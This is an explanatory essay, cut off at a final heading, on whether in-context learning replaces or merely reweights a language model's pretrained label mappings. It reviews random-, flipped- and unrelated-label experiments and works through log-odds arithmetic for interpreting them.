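# Does in-context learning replace pretrained label mappings or only reweight them?

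## What would count as replacing a label mapping, and what as reweighting it?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numerical parameters set by training). For example, someone who wants to sort film reviews by sentiment can give the model a few labelled reviews followed by a new one, and let it supply the missing label. Brown and colleagues showed in 2020 that large language models can handle ordinary classification tasks this way. Researchers still disagree about what the examples contribute. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) write that some researchers liken in-context learning to a general-purpose learning algorithm, while others doubt that models learn the relation between inputs and labels from a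 prompt at all.

A demonstration is an example in the prompt, made up of one input and its label. A label mapping is the rule that assigns a label word to every input, such as "positive" to favourable reviews. During pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and comes to associate "positive" with praise, so it is more likely to give one label than another before it has seen any demonstrations. This tendency is the pretrained prior. Demonstrations can agree with the prior or contradict it, and in some experiments large models have followed demonstrations that contradict it. An override occurs when a model answers by the demonstrated mapping more often than chance where that mapping contradicts the prior. This could happen even if the old mapping still operates at full strength and the demonstrations outweigh it, so an override does not prove that the prompt has replaced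 the old mapping.

### One prompt with four sets of labels

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives a sentiment prompt with the demonstrations "I hate this movie" and "This movie is great", followed by the unlabeled query "I like this movie". An experimenter can label the demonstrations in four ways.

| Labels | "I hate this movie" | "This movie is great" | Answer to the query under the demonstrated mapping |
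|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | by coin toss | by coin toss | none |
| Flipped | positive | negative | negative |
| Unrelated | foo | bar | bar |

When the demonstrations have correct labels, they favour the same answer as the prior, so a right answer doesn't show which of them produced it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that the correct-label version mixes. Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task the model already knows, and task learning means using them to acquire an input-label mapping it did not already have. In the film prompt, the model uses task recognition to identify that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and task learning to work out which of the two goes with praise.

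A prompt with random labels still shows the label words, the kind of text and the format, but no consistent rule connects reviews to labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels barely hurt performance across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. This shows how much a model can do without a consistent pairing, but not that it would ignore one, because random labels give it no competing rule to follow. A drop in performance is ambiguous too, because, as Kossen and colleagues point out, a capable model might notice that the labels are random and imitate them.

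Another problem with short, randomly labeled prompts is that two coin tosses give both reviews the same label half the time, and one-sided labels can lower accuracy. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, the opposite of the right answer, and accuracy on a simple dog-or-cat task fell to 12% or less.

Flipped labels put the prior and the demonstrations in conflict, and they are the only one of the four versions that can test for override. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that the experimenter still expects the usual answer after random labels, whereas after flipped labels the experimenter expects the new one. Some experimenters, including Wei and colleagues (2023) in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, still score flipped-label tests against the usual answers, so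 accuracy below 50% on a two-class task indicates override. Wei and colleagues also note that flipping half the labels at random amounts to using random labels.

Pan and colleagues define task recognition so that the answer depends on the inputs and the labels as two separate collections, not on which label is paired with which input. Flipping the labels in a prompt with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews leaves both collections unchanged, so a model that only recognised the task would give the same answer before and after. Any systematic change in the answers therefore shows that the pairing had an effect. It doesn't show how much the model's processing changed, because a flip is in one respect easy to learn. The reviews still fall into the same two groups and only the group names are swapped, so a model can follow flipped labels without changing how it distinguishes praise from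 blame.

Unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no prior link to sentiment for the demonstrations to oppose, so a model that labels new reviews correctly with them must have used the demonstrations. Experimenters have to check that the words are neutral. Pan and colleagues found that "0" leans towards "negative", and they assigned symbols to classes afresh for every prompt to cancel such biases. Kossen and colleagues tried both assignments of "A" and "B" to the classes and found them about equally easy to learn. Only the choice between the two words is evidence of a learned mapping, because a model can use the words without learning one. When Liu's demonstrations paired inputs with nonsense words in no consistent way, there was no mapping to learn, yet four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer.

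Success with "foo" and "bar" is not direct evidence of override, because the model had no pretrained mapping for those labels to override. Pan and colleagues also concede that a model might connect the new symbols to a concept it already had, which would make its success an advanced form of recognition.

### Three readings of a reversed answer

Suppose the flip works and the model labels "I like this movie" as "negative". Quite different processes could end in that word.

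In-context learning fully replaces the old mapping if that mapping no longer has any influence on the model's predictions. The demonstrations alone then determine the labels, and the model learns the flipped labels as readily as it would learn "foo" and "bar".

Alternatively, the old mapping could still favor "positive" as strongly as it did before the prompt, while the demonstrations have a stronger effect in the other direction. Removing some of them then brings back the old answer. This is reweighting, because the mapping itself hasn't changed.

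The remaining possibility is that the model computes the old answer and swaps the label. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that a model first builds an internal representation of the answer and then turns it into one of the label words in the prompt. The first step would be the same whether the labels are "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog". To test this, they copied the internal state at the last word of one run into another run with different label words, then checked whether the second run expressed the copied answer using its own label words. If the hypothesis extends to flipped labels, the model would still judge a favourable review to be favourable, but write "negative". Whether this counts as replacement depends on how one defines the mapping. I would count it as replacing the label mapping in the narrow sense,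 because the model attaches a new word to the same judgement, but not as replacing anything the model knows about films.

We cannot distinguish these processes from the final answer alone. In Liu's experiment with one-sided labels, a small Llama model always output the wrong label. Yet predictions read from its intermediate layers were close to 100% correct around layers 9 to 11 of 16, and the right answer had disappeared by layer 14. This shows that a model can output a wrong answer even when its intermediate layers contain the right one. It does not establish that a swap occurs with flipped labels, because Liu's labels were all identical.

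### The arithmetic of a constant pull

The difference between a lost mapping and an outweighed one is visible in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels. A value of 0 means the labels are equally likely, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the total back into a probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models in-context learning as such a sum, with one term for the prior and another for the examples, as in Bayesian updating.

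Take a favourable review for which the prior gives +3 to "positive", and let the demonstrations contribute 4 in whichever direction they point. For the demonstrated answer this gives:

$$\text{correct labels: } 4 + 3 = 7, \quad \sigma(7) \approx 0.999$$

$$\text{flipped labels: } 4 - 3 = 1, \quad \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$$

Both answers follow the prompt. The prior has not weakened, but it shows only in the lower confidence under flipped labels.

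Confidence of 0.73 with flipped labels proves little by itself, since weak demonstrations and no prior would produce it too. The size of the prior is half the difference between the log-odds with correct labels (7) and with flipped labels (1), which is 3. Unrelated labels provide a check, because they have no prior and should therefore give log-odds of 4, midway between the other two. Both steps assume that a demonstration has the same effect whichever labels it uses. A model with no separate prior would produce the same two probabilities if correct demonstrations contributed 7 and flipped ones contributed 1.

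The prior's pull can also be partial. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) multiply the prior's log odds by a weight before adding the evidence. A weight of 1 is the constant pull, and a weight of 0 is no influence. At 0.5, the flipped labels in the example would give log odds of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, or a probability of 0.92. Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic questions, but the evidence there consisted of outside claims, such as a calculator's report, so we can use the same scale for labelled demonstrations, but not the measured values.

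### What the measures can and cannot register

Accuracy measures how often the model prefers the label in the scoring key. It depends only on the sign of the log odds, so a scorer who counts the demonstrated answer as right gives log odds of 7 and 1 the same mark. Label probability, which researchers usually average as a log likelihood, also reflects the size of the log odds. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. In the worked example, it is about 0.01 bits with correct labels and 0.84 bits with flipped ones, where 1 bit is an even split. But entropy is the same whether the model gives a probability of 0.73 to "negative" or to "positive", so entropy alone doesn't show whether an override occurred.

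The same outputs can therefore support different conclusions, depending on the metric. Accuracy suggests that the new mapping has fully replaced the pretrained one, probability suggests that something still counteracts the new mapping, and entropy suggests only that the model is less sure. The choice of metric matters in practice, since Kossen and colleagues found large changes in confidence in cases where accuracy barely changed.

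Many published experiments nevertheless report accuracy alone. For two-class tasks, simple arithmetic puts such results on a common scale. Let $A_0$ be accuracy with correct demonstration labels and $A_1$ accuracy with all of them flipped, both scored against the usual answers. The share of a full reversal is

$$\frac{A_0 - A_1}{2A_0 - 1}$$

The denominator is how far accuracy would fall if the model reversed every answer. Its right answers would become wrong and its wrong answers right, so accuracy would go from $A_0$ to $1 - A_0$. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that drops from 80% to 20%. A share above 0.5 counts as override. When $A_0$ is 90%, the share is 0 if $A_1$ is also 90%, 0.5 if $A_1$ is at chance (50%), and 1 if $A_1$ is 10%.

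Like accuracy, the share can miss the prior's influence. If every review were like the one in the worked example, the share would be 1 even though the prior pulled at full strength. The share is also unstable when the model can barely do the task to begin with. At $A_0$ = 55% the denominator is 0.1, so a fall of five points moves the share from 0 to 0.5. Five points is about one standard error with 100 test examples, the number Wei and colleagues used per dataset. The share can also exceed 1, when the model sorts the reviews better under flipped labels than under correct ones.

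A share near 0.5 needs the most careful interpretation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that under inverted labels, 51.6% of answers on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, two collections of film reviews, matched the demonstrated label. This could mean that every review is a coin toss, or that some reviews flip consistently and others never do. Suppose half the reviews are glowing, with a prior of +6, and half are mild, with a prior of +2, and flipped demonstrations contribute 4 in the opposite direction. The glowing reviews keep their usual label with probability 0.88, and the mild ones take the flipped label with probability 0.88. Average accuracy is 50%, although no review is a toss-up. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to test the same reviews under many sets of demonstrations and look at each review separately.

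### What should happen as demonstrations accumulate

A single prompt length leaves too many explanations standing. The readings come apart further when the number of demonstrations, $N$, grows. Bigelow and colleagues write the log odds for the demonstrated behaviour as

$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset for the prior, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes each further example worth less than the last. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar form for models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompt. In the controlled task of *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), evidence instead builds up at a steady rate per demonstration, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. With a negative $b$ the model tips over at $N^* = (-b/\gamma)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$.

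For illustration, the table uses $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the evidence grows as the square root of $N$ and 16 demonstrations contribute 4, as in the worked example. Each entry gives the log odds of the demonstrated answer, with the probability in brackets.

| Demonstrations | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) |
| 4 | +5 (0.993) | −1 (0.27) |
| 16 | +7 (0.999) | +1 (0.73) |
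| 64 | +11 (0.99998) | +5 (0.993) |

The tipping point is at nine demonstrations. Under a constant pull, the difference between the columns stays at 6 however long the prompt gets, while the probabilities converge because both approach 1. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the prior had faded. Reviews with a stronger prior should also tip later. A review at +6 needs 36 demonstrations.

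If the old mapping loses its influence, the distance in log odds itself must shrink towards zero. With no demonstrations, the model has only its prior, so that influence must decline as demonstrations are added. The strength of a review's prior should gradually stop predicting how the model labels it.

If the model computes its usual judgement and then swaps the label, it should flip the label of a glowing review with the most confidence once it has learned the swap, because it is surest of that review's sentiment. Under a constant pull, that review is the hardest to flip. If the model is swapping, the usual judgement should also remain readable inside it at every prompt length, even when the output has reversed completely.

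A lasting gap in confidence between correct and flipped labels would not fit any of these forecasts neatly. Kossen and colleagues compare models with an idealised learner whose predictions keep improving as long as the demonstrations keep contradicting its initial preference. A model with a constant bias toward its pretrained mapping would eventually match that learner if the evidence from the demonstrations kept growing. If confidence under flipped labels levels off below confidence under correct ones, either the evidence has stopped growing or the model gives less weight to a flipped demonstration than to a correct one.

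## Do models learn from the labels in a prompt?

The dispute began in 2022, when *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* reported that random labels in a prompt did little harm to performance. The main replies appeared by the end of 2023, so the central experiments used models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. These experiments are evidence of how in-context learning can work, but only indirect evidence of how the best models of 2026 behave.

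Min and colleagues tested six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection and 10 for multiple-choice tasks. For each test item, they compared a prompt with no demonstrations, a prompt with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and a prompt with the same 16 inputs but with labels drawn at random from the task's label set. They used each model's probabilities to choose an answer in two ways. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input text most probable.

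Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly every model, with averages of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In several settings, demonstrations kept most of their benefit even when every label was wrong. With all labels wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its improvement from demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

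Other changes to the prompt lowered performance more. When the researchers replaced the demonstration inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, several models' scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Yet one model, which had extra training on in-context tasks, kept 95% of its improvement in classification when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random labels from the right set. Its improvement apparently depended on the label words and the format, and hardly at all on correct examples.

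Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing the relation between inputs and labels in the demonstrations. Under a broader definition that includes adapting to the kind of text, the label words and the format, the models did learn. The conclusion under the stricter definition led the researchers to predict that in-context learning may fail on tasks whose label mapping the model has not already acquired in pretraining.

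Similar scores with correct and random labels are evidence that a model doesn't learn from the pairing of inputs and labels only on tasks where the correct pairing could have helped. Correct labels add little for a model that can sort film reviews once it knows the task, whether or not it uses them, or for a model that cannot do the task at all. In both cases, the scores will be similar.

### What the average concealed

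Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that an average over many datasets had concealed large effects in some of them. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting performance:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the model's sensitivity to label correctness. It was about 0.31 over 17 classification datasets, meaning that accuracy fell roughly one point for every three-point drop in label correctness. On a two-class task, random labels are right half the time, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points compared with fully correct labels.

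Part of the disagreement comes from differences in set-up. Yoo and colleagues mainly used the direct method and accuracy scores, whereas Min and colleagues also used the channel method and scored classification by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method, more detailed task descriptions in the prompt, and calibration each made models less sensitive to wrong labels. Calibration corrects for a model's general preference for some label words.

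Sensitivity also varied greatly across datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. That gap does not by itself show that the model learned the pairing of texts and labels, because the dataset contains far more of one class than of the other. If nine in ten texts are "not hate", a model that ignores the pairing and always repeats the most common label in its prompt scores 90% with correct labels and 10% with flipped ones.

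Yoo and colleagues checked for this by using equal numbers of each label in prompts for the unbalanced datasets. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Label frequency explains some of the effect, but the pairing of inputs with labels still matters.

The models could barely do most of the tasks with sensitivity below 0.1, even with correct labels. Min and colleagues had also noticed that, under the direct method, three of their models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets. Including such tasks in an average makes labels look less important than they are on tasks where in-context learning works.

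To compare tasks, Yoo and colleagues also expressed the effect of correct labels as a fraction of the total benefit of demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

If a model scores 50% without demonstrations, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, the ratio is 10/30, or one third. The ratio makes sense only when demonstrations help, and with newer models they sometimes don't. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 93.6% without demonstrations and at most 85.6% in any of five demonstration settings. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 97.3% without demonstrations and at least 99.9% in all five. When a model scores that close to 100% without demonstrations, its accuracy has almost no room to rise, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the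 model has learned from its prompt.

### Random labels and the model's confidence

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label test, measuring the models' predicted probabilities as well as their accuracy. They used nine classification tasks and models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families, and tested every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. A single run can cover many of these numbers because a language model predicts each token of its input from the tokens before it. For example, a run over fifty labelled reviews gives the model's prediction for the second label after one demonstration, for the third after two, and so on. They averaged the results over 500 random selections of demonstrations.

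Their main measure was the log likelihood of the correct label. The table shows how much it fell when random labels replaced the correct ones in the prompt, at the largest number of demonstrations.

| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | Hate speech | MQP (medical question pairs) | RTE (entailment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LLaMa-2 13B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
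| LLaMa-2 70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.51 multiplies the typical probability of the right label by 0.60. That probability could fall from 95% to 57% on every review, and the model would still have perfect accuracy. The loss of 0.80 on AG News multiplies the typical probability by 0.45. The small numbers on the right should be interpreted differently, because the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on question pairs and on entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) even with correct labels.

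Random labels hurt accuracy as well as confidence. On SST-2, Falcon 40B was the only Falcon model whose accuracy fell much, but accuracy fell more often in the LLaMa families, sometimes almost to the level of guessing. When a model did better than guessing if given correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse. Kossen and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that predictions do not depend on how the prompt pairs inputs with labels.

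They gave four reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little:

- Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, which react more strongly than accuracy.
- They used 16 demonstrations, while the harm from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations.
- Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more.
- On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing, which leaves little performance to lose.

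Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations in a follow-up experiment, and the loss from random labels stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points at nearly every prompt length. But they used only GPT-J and a model with 774 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. Yoo and colleagues compared models up to the size of GPT-3 and found that sensitivity stopped rising at about 6 billion parameters, but their prompts held at most 16 demonstrations. Neither experiment could therefore have detected an effect that requires both a large model and a long prompt.

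Random-label demonstrations sometimes helped as well. On SST-2, the small Falcon models predicted better after some randomly labelled reviews than after none, though correct labels helped more. Kossen and colleagues attribute the improvement from random labels to task recognition.

### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition using prompts with random labels, and task learning using prompts with unrelated labels, usually numbers. They compared both with prompts that had correct labels, on 16 datasets with up to 32 demonstrations. The models were GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters.

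| Labels | Effect of a larger model | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | little change | little change |
| Unrelated | accuracy rises | accuracy rises in large models, hardly in small ones |
| Correct | lead over random labels grows | lead over random labels grows |

Even the smallest models showed recognition. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing, and the OPT model of the same size about 5. Learning depended on model size. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with unrelated labels as with correct ones, while small models hardly improved with more examples. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA also improved, but it still scored lower than it did with correct labels.

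These results explain how Min and colleagues could find a small effect that did not hold in general. In small models with few demonstrations, recognition provides most of the benefit, and random labels leave recognition intact. Larger models can also use the pairing of inputs and labels, so random labels hurt their performance more. Task difficulty matters too, since performance with unrelated labels improved quickly with model size in sentiment analysis but much less in natural language inference, the broader family of tasks that includes entailment.

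The separation is imperfect. Pan and colleagues' prompts described the task in ordinary language when the labels were random, but not when they were unrelated to the task. A small model's low score with numbers as labels could therefore reflect the missing description as well as an inability to learn the pairing. The flat result for random labels is also ambiguous, because a larger model might recognise tasks better but lose more accuracy when labels are inconsistent, and the two effects could cancel out in an average.

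Two other studies give evidence that recognition and learning are distinct. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at in-context learning overall. Yang and colleagues found that removing one set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) destroyed task recognition, while removing another set mainly lowered accuracy.

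Poor accuracy with unrelated labels can also understate what a model has learned. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J four sets of news articles as demonstrations. The sets had the same labels in the same order, but each leaned towards a different subject. When the articles leaned towards business, the model's average probability for the label "business" was 34%, against 25–28% with the other sets. Sports, world news and technology showed the same pattern. The subject of the articles pulled predictions towards the matching label, regardless of how the articles were labelled.

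Jang and colleagues then estimated this pull and corrected for it. They removed each demonstration in turn, had the model predict its label from the others, and averaged the predictions, including those for versions with the words shuffled. Dividing the model's label probabilities by that average raised GPT-J's mean F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) over 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60 with the usual labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with unrelated labels. The correction adds no new labelled examples, so the model must already have learned some of the pairing between inputs and labels from the prompt, but a bias towards certain labels had hidden this.

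### Tasks on which the prior cannot supply the answer

Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels on seven tasks, usually with 16 demonstrations per class. This lowered accuracy much more for small models than for large ones. On entailment, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM scored near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it. OpenAI's largest Codex model exceeded 80% on both entailment and hate speech, while the two smaller Codex models were at chance. Small models could also beat chance on film reviews, financial news and two other tasks, without many demonstrations.

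Wei and colleagues also used numbers, letters and names of fruit as labels for the largest Codex model, and swapped which label stood for which class. In most cases accuracy barely changed, so neither an accidental association between a label and a class nor a fixed preference for one label can explain the results in general.

The models still relied on the meaning of the inputs. When the researchers replaced words in a prompt with other words from the same prompt, the small models did no better than chance once 25–50% of the words had changed. Large models tolerated more changes, but even the largest Codex and PaLM models failed on almost every dataset when the words were completely scrambled. They had learned to attach "foo" to a kind of review rather than to arbitrary strings of words. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) develops this kind of manipulation into a way to measure learning by applying a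 substitution cipher to the demonstration inputs, so that one token systematically stands for another.

A model might also succeed with "foo" and "bar" by copying the label of a similar demonstration. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence on this by testing four InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions) with demonstrations from one collection of film reviews and test items from another. The table lists the models from smallest to largest.

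| Model | Both from SST-2 | SST-2 demonstrations, Rotten Tomatoes test | Rotten Tomatoes demonstrations, SST-2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| text-babbage-001 | 91% | 63% | 61% |
| text-curie-001 | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| text-davinci-001 | 93% | 93% | 92% |

The smallest model reached 80% with unrelated labels but fell to about chance when the reviews came from elsewhere, so it had not learned a rule that favourable reviews are "bar". The two larger models applied the mapping to those reviews with almost no loss. Copying is a greater concern when an experimenter chooses demonstrations for their resemblance to the test item. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item according to the most similar labelled examples. It also changes the labels of the retrieved demonstrations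 to test whether a model follows them or written definitions of the categories when the two disagree.

Wei and colleagues removed ordinary language altogether in another experiment. They generated lists of $N$ whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, multiplied each number by a hidden coefficient, added the results, and labelled the list according to whether the total exceeded a threshold:

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_Nx_N > t$$

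The prompt contained 16 lists from each side of the threshold, but not the coefficients or $t$. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points with 16 numbers per list, and it also beat guessing with 64. Smaller Codex models beat guessing by at most 9 points with 16 numbers. Scale did not help the PaLM models in the same way, since all three sizes performed about equally well on lists of eight numbers. No model in either family outperformed a support vector machine, a standard classification algorithm.

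The model could not have recalled a known mapping, because the researchers drew new hidden coefficients at random. But the task may be easier than it looks, because the published procedure appears to draw the coefficients from the same positive range as the inputs. If so, lists of larger numbers tend to have larger weighted sums, and a model can do well without learning the individual coefficients. When the threshold is in the middle of the range, comparing the plain sum of the numbers with a cutoff would give the right label about five times in six, which is better than the reported 69% (19 points above guessing). The model would still have to learn the cutoff, and which label goes on which side of it, from the demonstrations. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned something from the labels, but weak evidence that it learned the full linear rule.

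Kossen and colleagues tested a mapping that could not have been in the training data because it came from private messages. They took the last 151 Slack messages between two of the paper's authors and removed 42, such as links and meeting notes, which left 58 from one author and 51 from the other. They cut each message to at most 200 characters, shuffled them, and had models identify the author of a new message from labelled examples.

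Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B did better than guessing, and in the LLaMa-2 family performance improved with model size and the number of examples. The models could not have learned either person's private writing style in pretraining, so they must have used the labels in the prompt. This contradicts the prediction that in-context learning fails for mappings the model did not learn in pretraining.

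The models could have matched messages to authors without learning a new concept of style. Many messages were about arranging meetings, and one person may have proposed times more often than the other. Consecutive messages from the same author also counted as separate examples, so a test message could share a topic with a demonstration sent moments earlier. Both shortcuts depend on the pairing of messages with authors, so neither supports the claim that models ignore it. But both would let a model combine features it already understood with labels it had just seen. Whether that counts as learning a new task depends on the theory of task learning.

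### Why random labels say little about flipped ones

A model that keeps its accuracy under random labels could still abandon its pretrained mapping under flipped labels, because random labels mostly cancel each other out, while flipped labels all support the reverse mapping.

Suppose the prior gives a favourable review log odds of +3 for "positive", and each of 16 demonstrations adds 0.25 if its label is correct and subtracts 0.25 if it is wrong. With $w$ wrong labels, the total is

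$$3 + 0.25(16 - 2w) = 7 - 0.5w$$

| Demonstration labels | Wrong labels | Log odds for "positive" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | +7 | positive |
| Random | 8 on average | +3 on average | almost always positive |
| Flipped | 16 | −1 | negative |

The answer changes only if at least 15 of the 16 labels are wrong, which happens in 17 of the 65,536 possible sequences of coin tosses. Accuracy would therefore be practically the same with correct and random labels, as Min and colleagues found in many settings. Yet this imaginary model uses every label and reverses its answer when all of them are flipped. Some of the larger models that Wei and colleagues tested also fell well below chance with flipped labels.

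Lower confidence under random labels, like the losses that Kossen and colleagues measured, shows that the pairing has an effect but not that the demonstrations can overcome the prior. If the prior were +5, for example, random labels would lower the log odds from +9 to about +5, making the model less confident. Flipped labels would lower the log odds only to +1, so the answer would still be "positive".

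The example also shows a weakness in the straight line that Yoo and colleagues fitted. Accuracy on this review stays at 100% until 14 labels are wrong and then collapses, so a line between the two ends would predict a loss at the midpoint, where accuracy is still 100%. Min and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that they drew labels at random, whereas their critics estimated performance under random labels by interpolating from wrong ones. Over many reviews with different priors, accuracy would fall more gradually, which may be why a line fitted the averaged results fairly well.

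## Do large models reverse their answers when labels are flipped?

In the best-known test of override, Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in a prompt. They tested five families of language models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. The Flan-PaLM models are the three PaLM models with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models were not public.

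The models sorted film reviews and financial news by sentiment, detected hate speech, judged entailment, recognised duplicate questions, and separated subjective from objective sentences. Wei and colleagues left out a seventh dataset because it has six classes, and they left out entailment for PaLM because the prompts were too long. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in total. They tested 100 items per dataset, each with its own set of demonstrations. They raised the proportion of flipped labels from 0 to 100% but always scored answers against the unflipped labels, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would score 0% once every label was flipped.

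The largest reported fall was in text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model. Its average accuracy was 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all labels flipped. PaLM reached 31% at its lowest. GPT-3 models fell to about the level of guessing but not significantly below it, and the accuracy of small models in general changed little. (A summary on Google's research blog attributes the fall to 22.5% to a Codex model, code-davinci-002, but the paper itself names text-davinci-002.)

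For text-davinci-002, the share of a full reversal is

$$\frac{90.3 - 22.5}{2 \times 90.3 - 100} = \frac{67.8}{80.6} \approx 0.84$$

This is a clear override, since the share is far above 0.5, but it is incomplete. A full reversal would have brought accuracy down to 9.7%, almost 13 points lower than observed. With about 600 test items across the six datasets, the standard error of the average is less than two points, so sampling noise doesn't explain either the override or the shortfall.

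The average doesn't show where the shortfall comes from. If the model had reversed its answers completely on five of the six tasks and not at all on the sixth, average accuracy would have been 23.1%, almost the same as the reported figure. Partial reversal on every task could produce a similar average. Some models, especially small ones, also occasionally gave an answer that was not one of the labels. Such an answer counts as wrong, so it lowers accuracy without any reversal.

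PaLM's share depends on its accuracy with correct labels. A fall to 31% corresponds to a share of 0.82 if that accuracy was 80%, and 0.71 if it was 95%. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance. Wei and colleagues describe GPT-3 as able to remove its prior but not override it, but the result could also mean that the prior and the demonstrations were about equally strong.

### Flipped labels are harder to learn than new ones

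If a prompt completely replaced the old mapping, a model should learn flipped labels as easily as unrelated ones such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues compared the two conditions, this time counting the flipped answer as correct. Accuracy was almost always higher with unrelated labels. The difference was largest in medium-sized models and reached 74 points for text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model scored 94% there with unrelated labels, which suggests it scored about 20% with flipped ones. It could learn to match new words to each kind of review, but it mostly kept the usual answer when the words already had a meaning.

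The largest models also did worse with flipped labels than with unrelated ones, although the gap was smaller than for smaller models. This is evidence against complete replacement of pretrained label mappings, even in the models that most clearly overrode their priors.

The rising proportion of flipped labels can help to measure how strong the prior is. Wei and colleagues expected a model that follows the demonstrations to fall below 50% accuracy once more than half of the labels are flipped. That is correct for a model with no prior, but a prior delays the fall. Suppose the prior contributes log odds of $c$ to the usual answer, and each of $N$ demonstrations contributes $d$ towards the answer its label supports. If a proportion $p$ of the labels is flipped, the log odds of the usual answer are

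$$c + dN(1 - 2p)$$

They reach zero at

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2dN}$$

With a prior of 3, a contribution of 0.25 per demonstration and 32 demonstrations, the turning point is 69%, or 22 flipped labels.

### How much of the difference is due to size?

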